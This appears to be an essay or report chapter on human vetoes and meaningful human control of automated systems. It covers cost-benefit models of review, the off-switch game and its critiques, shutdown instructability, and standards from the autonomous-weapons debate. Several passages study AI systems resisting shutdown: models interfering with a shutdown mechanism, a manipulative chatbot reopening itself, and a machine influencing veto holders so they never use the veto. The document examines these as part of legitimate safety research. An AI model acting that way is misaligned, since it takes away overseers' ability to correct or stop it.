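Even harm that is easy to recognise can come to light too late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes supervision in which people set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. This scales to any number of decisions, but the people in charge see harm to individuals late. A director who reads a quarterly report on successful appeals will learn about the wrongful stops after the families have missed their rent. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) raises the same difficulty for plans to switch off an AI system once it becomes dangerously capable. By the time people see the danger, the system may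 already be able to prevent its shutdown.

Stopping a system may not work either. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that simply switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has passed its work on to other agents may achieve nothing. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with an explicit shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Such interference is a problem for the veto whether or not the models have anything like a motive.

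Even careful reviewers cannot make up for the failure of the fourth assumption. A lender's software might approve 60% of applicants from one district and 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. If each rejected file is borderline, a reviewer reading the files one at a time would find nothing outrageous. Rejected applicants would not detect the disparity either, because, as *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) points out, a person who suffers harm cannot tell whether it is an isolated incident or part of a pattern. The paper proposes collecting individual reports and testing whether one group reports harm disproportionately often. On real mortgage decisions, its method identified such groups from comparatively few reports. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues, in a legal context, that discrimination which is hard to detect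 in one case shows up in disparities across a population. To address harms of this kind, someone has to compare outcomes across groups and have the authority to suspend the software.

### What a veto is worth

In most real arrangements the assumptions hold for some decisions and fail for others, so reviewers catch a share of the intolerable ones. What that share is worth depends on six quantities:

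- *p*, the share of decisions that are intolerable;
- *H*, the cost of an intolerable decision that goes through;
- *B*, the benefit of an acceptable decision;
- *d*, the detection rate, the share of intolerable decisions that reviewers reject;
- *f*, the false rejection rate, the share of acceptable decisions that they reject;
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one decision.

Reviewers save *H* whenever they reject an intolerable decision, lose *B* whenever they reject an acceptable one, and cost *c* every time. On average, then, a veto adds this much per decision:

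*pdH* − (1 − *p*)*fB* − *c*

For the benefits agency, *p* is 0.03. Suppose a wrongful stop loses 100 units, a justified stop gains 5, and each review uses 0.5. Suppose also that caseworkers reject 60% of the wrongful stops and 5% of the justified ones. The veto then adds about 1.06 units per decision (1.8 − 0.24 − 0.5). Without review, the software is worth 1.85 units per decision (0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100), so the veto increases its value by more than half. The table varies the detection rate and keeps the other values fixed.

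| Detection rate | Gain from the veto per decision | Wrongful stops that go through each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.14 | 240 |
| 0.25 | about 0 | 225 |
| 0.60 | 1.06 | 120 |
| 0.97 | 2.17 | 9 |

Below a detection rate of about 25%, the agency would do better on average to drop the caseworkers' review and let the software decide alone. At a rate of 60%, the caseworkers reject 180 wrongful stops a month and 485 acceptable ones, so nearly three in four of their rejections are mistakes. A manager who noticed this might tell them to reject fewer stops, but that could easily be bad advice when the harm from a wrongful stop is twenty times the benefit of a justified one.

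Similar rules exist for other kinds of work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives one for software that reads figures from documents. Under its rule, a person should check a figure if the probability that the software read it correctly is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the probability that an error remains after the check, *c* is the cost of the check and *L* is the loss from an error. Applied to the agency at a detection rate of 20%, the rule gives a threshold of 0.971. The agency's software is right 97% of the time, so the rule narrowly favours review, whereas the table shows a loss from it. The results differ because caseworkers reject some acceptable stops. The simple rule leaves these rejections out unless they are added to *r*, and the paper notes that a practical version may need to include errors that reviewers introduce.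 *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculates what a payments business gains by dropping some of its human review.

In some fields, false rejections do the most harm. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models security analysts who check a system's alerts and are right 90% of the time. When they check every alert instead of a small share, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the organisation also detects 88.5% of attacks instead of 97.1%, because the analysts dismiss some real attacks. In the formula, *B* would be large for this team, and a veto on every alert could easily do more harm than good.

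All of this trades one kind of outcome against another, which people refuse to do with intolerable decisions. Suppose the agency therefore requires that at most 1 in 1,000 of all its decisions be a wrongful stop that goes through. Then *p*(1 − *d*) must not exceed 0.001, so *d* must reach about 0.97, and the caseworkers would have to catch 290 of the 300. Caseworkers who catch 180 are well worth their wages, but they let through 12 in 1,000, so the veto does not meet the limit, as the director's argument depends on it doing. Improving the software would help as much as improving the reviewers. If only 0.5% of its proposals were wrongful, a detection rate of 80% would be enough.

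### Why the detection rate depends on understanding

The director could try to reach 97% by telling caseworkers to be more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, shows what this would cost. It separates a reviewer's readiness to reject from the ability to tell good cases from bad, called sensitivity:

sensitivity = Φ⁻¹(*d*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*)

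Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Caseworkers with a detection rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 5% have a sensitivity of about 1.9. If sensitivity stays fixed while the detection rate rises to 97%, the false rejection rate rises to about 47%. The caseworkers would meet the agency's limit by refusing nearly half of the acceptable stops, and the gain from the veto would shrink from 1.06 to about 0.1. A test of reviewers therefore also has to count both rates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) observes that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious.

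Suspicion can still be a useful stopgap. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that an organisation whose automated checker has just failed could raise its staff's detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by letting false alarms rise from 5% to 20%. With the agency's costs, that change would turn a loss of 0.10 per decision into a gain of 0.05, but caseworkers would also reject four times as many acceptable stops.

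To raise sensitivity itself, reviewers need better evidence or a better idea of where to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of evidence with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts written by another AI, in which the experimenters had planted errors, and it could look up a limited number of facts. When it could only read the draft, it caught none of the errors. With one lookup it caught 32%, with three 48%, and with nine all of them. When it had a single lookup, it checked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by choosing at random, so it had some sense of what looked doubtful. People may do better or worse than this model, but they too need something to compare a proposal with.

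At the benefits agency, a lookup might be a phone call to the household. The agency cannot thoroughly investigate 10,000 cases a month. But if 270 of the 300 wrongful stops fall on the 1,000 households with disordered paperwork, and the agency knows that the software reacts to disordered paperwork, it can investigate those 1,000 properly and accept the software's decision in most of the other cases. That alone could bring the detection rate close to 90%. The agency can do this because it knows the software's effective objective, which is a problem for premise 2. A power to refuse reduces how much people need to understand, but they still need to understand something. A caseworker needs some idea of what sort of household the software gets wrong, as well as the facts about the household in question.

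That knowledge can fade while the software works well. In Gan and Gan's model, which uses illustrative numbers, an organisation with a very informative automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for an organisation with a less informative one. But the more informative checker gives the organisation less reason to keep its staff in practice. When the checker first fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at the other organisation. The closest real evidence Gan and Gan cite is a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the fall.

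### The off-switch game

The benefits software can only make proposals, but a system that can act in the world in many ways might be able to get around the person who is supposed to check it. The value of the veto then also depends on how the machine behaves. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine that pursues a goal would have reason to let people switch it off. Almost any goal seems to give the machine a reason not to. For example, a robot built only to fetch coffee does better with its switch disabled, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

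The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to produce as much value as possible for the human, but it doesn't know how much she would value the action.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −20. The table compares its options, including deferring to humans who make mistakes.

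| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
| Defer to a human who is right 80% of the time | 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 | 4.4 |
| Defer to a human who is right half the time | 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 | 0.5 |

A robot does best to defer to a faultless human because she blocks its action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never loses by deferring to her, and it strictly gains if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot needs no special rule to protect its off switch, since being switched off is evidence that it misjudged what she wanted.

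With a fallible human the result depends on how sure the robot is. In the example it prefers to wait as long as she is right more than about 54% of the time. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, she would have to be right more than 90% of the time. At complete certainty it would wait only for someone who never errs. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

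Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

where the slope is how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and a correction means that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a discerning human favour waiting, while confidence and arbitrary corrections count against it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the robot should sometimes not wait. It would be irresponsible, they write, for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch.

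Designers cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The reviewer's competence therefore matters, because a reviewer who misses most bad decisions gives weak protection and, in the game, also weakens the machine's incentive to leave that protection in place.

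### Objections to the game

The proof assumes that the robot reads the human's wishes correctly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) relaxes this assumption with an example in which an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is reliable. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misleads, because Rob mishears or because she deceives herself, booking without asking has the higher expected value. Neth adds that some machines may not value information at all, for instance if designers make them especially averse to the worst case, so that they give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. The game was meant to spare designers from specifying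 human preferences exactly, but on Neth's account they must instead get the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which is presumably just as hard.

A simple programming error can do more damage. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the system's formula for human values has a 10% chance of containing a wrong sign, and the system doesn't account for that possibility. In half of the faulty cases, the system calculates a large gain from an action whose value to people is -50, so it ignores the instruction to shut down. These cases lower the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the system can add at best, and no strategy available to the humans makes the arrangement worthwhile. If engineers instead hard-code the system to obey the shutdown instruction, people can obtain an expected value of 0.9. This works only while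 the system cannot reach its goal without passing the point where people can press the shutdown button.

Even with shared aims and a perfectly rational human, the two sides may know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

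| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the expected value is 1. A human with the old system says no because running the code would give her an average payoff of -1, but she then misses the payoff of 3 she would have had when the code suited her system. If the assistant runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the expected value is 1.75, so under the best joint strategy the assistant sometimes acts without asking her. Deferring is safe again when the human knows everything the assistant knows. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies can backfire, and that giving the human somewhat more information can make the assistant defer less.

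Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a machine that falls outside the game's assumptions because it treats its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being overruled. Any chance of a veto lowers how fully such a machine can expect to achieve its goal. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out harming people in general, but it need not rule out managing the few who hold the veto, for instance by influencing them so that they never use it, which would leave the veto in place but without force. Clark concedes that it is contested how often real systems hold goals in this way. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems to a similar effect, showing that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even to their own detriment.

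Conitzer discusses reversing the incentive by giving a system the primary goal of being switched off, but such a system might first create other powerful systems to make sure that it stays off. The off-switch game still helps explain why overconfident machines are hard to correct, but it gives an operator no good reason to rely on a machine to wait when a stop that the machine cannot influence is available.

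### Later definitions of human control

Carey and Everitt set out what a person and a machine must both do for the person to be in control of shutdown. Their running example is a very capable chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can manipulate a user into staying, and when she asks it to stop, it can open a new window and carry on. They define three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
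- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she should expect letting the system continue to be worse than stopping it.
- **Caution:** the expected outcome of shutting the system down is no worse than neutral.

Requiring caution rules out systems that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable. The benefits software would become indispensable if the agency dismissed everyone able to process claims by hand. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown instructable" if it obeys, is cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. They prove that such a system never has negative expected value for the person.

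The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because vigilance depends on the information a person has. A caseworker who sees only a score knows that the average proposal is worth 1.85, so she can confirm all 10,000 and count as perfectly vigilant. The expected value is positive, as promised, but 300 households lose their income. A person can also be vigilant by demanding shutdown every time. Carey and Everitt note that more information about what the system will do lets her be vigilant with fewer such demands. The caseworkers face the same trade-off between suspicion and understanding.

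Carey and Everitt's definitions also separate being in control from getting a good result. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its user and disregards her instructions, but works out what she really wants and shuts down whenever that would be best for her. They call this "shutdown alignment". It serves her well until she wants her instructions followed. To test for control, they ask whether the system would still leave her no worse off than shutdown would if her wishes and instructions changed. They prove that a system can pass this test for every change that leaves her as vigilant as before only if it obeys her and ensures that she is vigilant.

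Carey and Everitt offer a procedure for building such a system that works in principle, but to apply it directly, designers would need a correct account of what the person values, and if they had one they would hardly need her instructions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks a system's aims. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task itself. The aims are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for failing to defer. Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a system can obey perfectly and still do harm on average. The proof that the ranked system benefits people has to assume a vigilant human, which the agency lacks.

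### Decisions that people may want to keep

The discussion so far has judged a veto only by its results. An opposing view holds that people should make some decisions even when their involvement makes the results less accurate. On this view, a court that takes a child from its parents owes them a judgment by someone who can listen, be persuaded and answer for the outcome, even if an automated system would make fewer errors. The example of the manipulative chatbot gives this view some support, because the chatbot serves its user well and the user still has grounds for complaint.

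Measures of accuracy may also miss part of what people contribute. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment on deciding which child protection reports to investigate. Staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than staff without it did, or than the algorithm alone would have. For the groups that the algorithm alone would have investigated more, the extra investigations were not associated with a greater reduction in harm. This is a good reason to keep people involved in such work, but because it depends on their improving the results, it cannot show that people should decide where they make the results worse.

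In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formally analyse what people lose by keeping control of a robot. When people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can always do better for them than one that follows their literal orders. They nevertheless recommend that robots err on the side of obedience, partly because a robot's model of what people want may be wrong. The opposing view goes beyond this caution about the machine and would keep the decision with people even if the machine's model were right.

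At a detection rate of 20%, the agency's veto adds 0.14 units of harm per decision, or about 1,400 units a month, as much as 14 additional wrongful stops. A society may decide that human decisions are worth this harm, but it should then make sure that people actually make them. The EDPS warns that adding a person to the process does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. A caseworker who confirms a proposal after eight seconds has not heard the affected person's case. The opposing view is persuasive for decisions such as taking a child into care, and less so for reading an X-ray, where most patients presumably want the right answer above all. Where it applies, a right to reject the software's proposals is not enough, because a person has to hear the case and reach a judgment, with software at most gathering the facts.

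## Choosing a standard of meaningful human control

If people are supposed to make a decision themselves, or at least be able to refuse it, someone has to be able to check whether that is true in practice. A caseworker who confirms an automated proposal after eight seconds has the same job title and presses the same button as one who phones the household first. The best-known name for the difference between them is "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since developed it into several standards with different requirements.

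### Why "human control" was too weak

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to prevent harm from weapons, replied that this meant too little. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) points out that even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who set some parameters of its mission, such as the area it searched or the kind of target. If that is enough for human control, the minister's pledge doesn't rule out even fully autonomous weapons.

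Article 36 asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why the system had suggested a particular target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to be accountable for the outcome.

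Article 36 (2016) later reduced the case for "meaningful human control" to two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates it, without understanding what is happening, is not in control in any substantive sense. The group also wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. It added that, in equally complex surroundings, people have less control over a system that operates over a larger area or for longer, because they can predict less of what it will meet. Benefits software that runs for two years without a review raises a similar problem, since households and rules change in the meantime.

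The words "over individual attacks" matter because without them, the phrase "meaningful human control" leaves open what humans are supposed to control. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people were already leaving them out. Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the idea of "an attack" until one human judgement covered many separate uses of force. The same could happen at the benefits agency. If the director signs a single approval for the month's 10,000 stops, nobody has made a decision about any individual household.

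### A standard drawn from existing practice

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, started from weapons that people already use. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they objected to a definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting an attack. Soldiers have lacked perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and they cannot stop a stone after releasing it from a sling. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition almost no past use of force would satisfy does little to show what autonomy changes.

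They set the boundary with two cases. In the first, a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and gets all the information from sensors and computers. The pilot is still in control because he or she combines that information with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether firing is lawful and appropriate. In the second, a person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, the person is firing it without meaningful control.

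Horowitz and Scharre concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- designers have made and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and operators have the training to do so.

A caseworker who sees only a score and clicks "confirm" does not meet Horowitz and Scharre's standard. She would need enough of the file to judge whether the stop is lawful, and the agency would have to test its software and train her to use it. She would not need the complete picture, since Horowitz and Scharre let people rely on others' decisions as long as they don't do so blindly.

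This standard is practical, but it relies on assumptions about current practice. Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, observes that participants in the debate assume people control existing weapons, and usually consider only the weapon and its operator during use. A benefits agency that used the same method would ask how its caseworkers made decisions before it introduced the software. If they had decided hastily, the agency would set a low standard.

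The standard also gives limited protection against an unknown objective. The doctors who used the health-cost algorithm to help enroll patients made conscious decisions and could look at each patient's records. They might well have met all three components. But the fault was in what the score measured, and the software would have passed a test against future cost.

### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

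The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven begin with the question of when people are responsible for their own actions. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even though their actions have causes, such as processes in the brain. Two compatibilists, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, call the kind of control that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions.

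The first condition is that the mechanism producing the action must respond to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person acting through it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with severe agoraphobia may fail this condition, because he may see someone in need of help in the street, recognise the reason to go out, and still be unable to. The second condition is that the mechanism must be the person's own, which excludes people acting under brainwashing or manipulation. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this second condition, because she knows she is relying on chance and cannot blame the coin.

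*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) treats a machine, together with the people and procedures around it, as part of the mechanism through which humans act, and then adapts the two conditions.

**Tracking** replaces the requirement to respond to reasons. The system must demonstrably respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons concern, however many layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Suppose a viewer sees Federer beat Nadal at Wimbledon, believes he has won this year's final, and switches off. Rain had interrupted the match and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, but Federer goes on to win this year's too. The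 viewer's belief is true only by luck, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost.

A machine can be right in much the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without fail. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background and the husky pictures didn't, and the classifier was responding to the snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it failed the tracking condition despite its excellent record.

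**Tracing** replaces ownership. It requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose that the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Although everyone means well, the weapon is outside meaningful human control because nobody in either group meets both requirements.

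Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to help prevent accidents as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. A person who both understands the system and feels responsible for it is able and motivated to prevent an accident. That person doesn't have to be near the machine at the time. We hold a drunk driver responsible, for example, even if she was in no state to make responsible choices at the wheel, because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive.

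### One condition without the other

The benefits agency can fail either condition while meeting the other. Suppose first that its director has had the software audited and learned that it reacts to disordered paperwork. She knows that she will answer for wrongful stops, and she wants only households that aren't entitled to benefits to lose them. Replacing the software will take six months, and until then she keeps it running while caseworkers confirm nearly everything it proposes. Tracing holds because the director understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. But tracking fails, because if a flood destroyed an entitled family's documents, the software would propose stopping their benefit and very likely nobody would prevent it.

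Suppose the replacement works well. Its proposals change with a household's income and are unaffected by untidy papers. The supplier's engineers know that the software depends on employers' wage reports and goes wrong when these arrive late, which seldom happens. They assume that the agency watches for this. A new director accepts full responsibility but believes that the software can cope with any data. The system meets the tracking condition, at least to a reasonable threshold, but not the tracing condition. Families are much better off than before until the wage reports arrive late and nobody who understands the problem feels obliged to act.

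The two failures need different remedies. The second agency needs a conversation between the engineers and the director, a written warning and some training. Until its new software arrives, the first agency could use the old software only for households with complete records and have caseworkers assess the others from scratch, because a system has to track reasons only in the circumstances in which it is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists but can remain under control if it has a lane to itself.

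Tracking applies to the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so good caseworkers can be responsive where the software is not. To find out whether they are, the agency can give the paired test cases suggested earlier to the caseworkers as well as the software.

### Whose reasons count

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but the definition doesn't specify whose. For a self-driving car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the public authority's traffic rules priority over a driver's private interpretation of them. They accept that people who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it, because they may differ over which reasons are relevant. They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control, because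 it responds to her reasons.

Whether that verdict is right depends on which of two senses of "reason" is meant. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on, which may be mistaken. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The caseworker who saw another woman's wages in a mother's file had a motivating reason to stop the benefit. The mother's lack of any other income was a normative reason to keep paying it, though the caseworker didn't know about it. Software that tracked the caseworker's motivating reason would also wrongly stop the benefit.

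The theory of guidance control also seems to require normative reasons. Someone with an overpowering addiction acts on beliefs and desires like everyone else, but she has lost the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping. On this reading, an agency that keeps faulty software because the errors save money does not have meaningful human control, however well the software serves its budget.

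On this reading, tracking may not show who is responsible. The fact that a family will go hungry may be an equally strong reason against the stop for the caseworker, the director and the programmer. If so, a system that responds to this fact is not responding to any one of them in particular. The most plausible reply is to use the tracking condition to judge whether the arrangement responds to the right considerations, and the tracing condition alone to determine who answers for it. This division also suits someone judging an existing arrangement, because the two questions call for different evidence, test cases for the first and interviews for the second.

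### Four properties that designers can work towards

Tracking and tracing define a result but not how to reach it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), written by a group of engineers, philosophers and designers, derives four properties from them. One of its two examples is an employer that uses software to score video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The software learned from interviews with current employees and from their annual performance reviews. Candidates who score above a pass mark go through to the next round. Neither the candidates nor the employer get an explanation of the scores.

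The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the conditions in which an automated vehicle can operate, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to what a system ought to do. Everyone knows that a hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. For hiring software, someone has to work out with the people affected what it should do, and write that down. The employer might care about reducing discrimination, and the candidates about being able to present themselves in their own way.

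The second is that people and software have compatible representations of the task. In hiring, this mainly means that candidates, employer and software use the same concept of competence, which is hard to achieve for qualities such as creativity or teamwork. At the benefits agency, the director's idea of "no longer entitled" is incompatible with the pattern the software has learned.

The third concerns the match between a person's responsibility and her power. Drawing on earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, the group proposes an ordering:

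ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and they should have authority only over what they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A manager who has the final say over whom to hire but signs off the software's recommendations without assessing anyone has authority without ability. So does the caseworker who has eight seconds per file. If the agency then holds her responsible for a wrongful stop, it is holding her responsible for a decision she was not able to control.

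The fourth property requires explicit links between what the software does and the human decisions behind it, with a log of who decided what. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. They add it so that others can check the links for themselves.

These properties are easier to check than the two conditions they serve, and the third is probably the most useful test for an organisation with limited time. They are less helpful for finding out what a system pursues. An employer could write a good statement of what its hiring software ought to reward while the software kept rewarding whatever past managers had praised in performance reviews, so somebody still has to compare the statement with the software's behaviour. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that checking whether a system stays within its moral domain cannot be a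 yes-or-no test, because people disagree about where the boundaries lie.

### What the control is supposed to achieve

People who agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" can want that control for different purposes. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini note that states agree only that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. The paper gives the human three roles: a fail-safe who prevents a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack, someone who can be held accountable, and a moral agent who ensures that a machine does not make decisions about people's lives.

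The philosopher Eggert is more sceptical. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eggert raises three problems with the notion of meaningful human control, concerning compliance, dignity and responsibility. These correspond closely to the three roles, and the benefits agency shows how easily an arrangement can fulfil one role but not another. Caseworkers who catch 180 of the 300 wrongful stops each month still let 120 through, so they are an unreliable fail-safe. The agency can still hold someone accountable, even if unfairly, because it can name the caseworker who confirmed each stop. Whether the arrangement respects the families depends instead on whether anybody listened to them.

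One could conclude that "meaningful human control" covers several things that deserve separate names. A more modest conclusion is that an organisation should state which purpose each person serves. The caseworker might be the fail-safe, the director might be accountable, and a third person might hear the families. Problems arise when an agency cites one role as proof that it has filled the others.

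### Vagueness, and the use of people as labels

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming "an empty platitude" or, worse, leading to bad policy. A month later, CNAS (2015) told delegates at the UN talks that it took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary.

Article 36 answered the criticism that "meaningful human control" is vague by saying it had offered the phrase to structure the debate, not to conclude it. Any other adjective, such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", would be just as vague until states agreed on what control requires. UNIDIR adds that the laws of war already contain undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". This defence is fair for a treaty, where courts, military manuals and years of argument can supply the phrase's meaning, but weak for a purchasing contract or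 an agency's internal policy, where perhaps nobody ever will. Even internationally, the concept still has no universally accepted definition and no place in existing humanitarian law, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025).

An undefined term of approval is also useful for advertising. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human, and they criticize the label "human in the loop" on these grounds. In early work on remotely operated machines, the loop was a circuit that carried information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to motors, and engineers could extend it to include a person. Software that scores loan applicants has no such return path, so the label suggests a control that nobody has built. Wilson and colleagues ask what effect the person has on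 the decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

The phrase "meaningful human control" can be abused in the same way. "Meaningful" was supposed to exclude token involvement, but a supplier can print the whole phrase in a brochure as easily as the shorter label. An agency that claims to have meaningful human control should therefore name the standard it has adopted and show the results. For tracking, these would be test cases in which the decisions changed when the relevant facts did.

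### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies use the term "human oversight" more often than "human control", and the two are easy to confuse. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two ways a person can be involved while a system runs. Involvement is constitutive if the system cannot produce a decision without the person. It is corrective if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux see the person's role as different in kind in the two cases, although a well-known scale of automation places them at neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

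The benefits agency can tell which arrangement it has by asking what would happen if no caseworkers came to work on Monday. All payments would continue if caseworkers are a gate, whereas every proposed stop would go ahead if they are a switch.

Corrective involvement also differs in its timing. A supervisor may intervene before decisions take effect, for example by reviewing a day's batch before releasing it. An auditor who reads the logs a week later can improve only future decisions. People can also set limits in advance and revise them with experience. An automated car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but people can adjust how sensitive the brakes are. When people set limits, they judge whether the range of permitted decisions is acceptable rather than judging a particular decision. This may be the only workable kind of involvement for software that acts very fast or on a very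 large scale.

Baum and Laux define oversight as a corrective role. An overseer must have systematic preparation and be able to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Having to approve every stop therefore does not by itself make a caseworker an overseer, because she is part of the process that needs overseeing. She can fill both roles, but then she is checking her own work and may lack the distance to do it well. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, or designing the software to show where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

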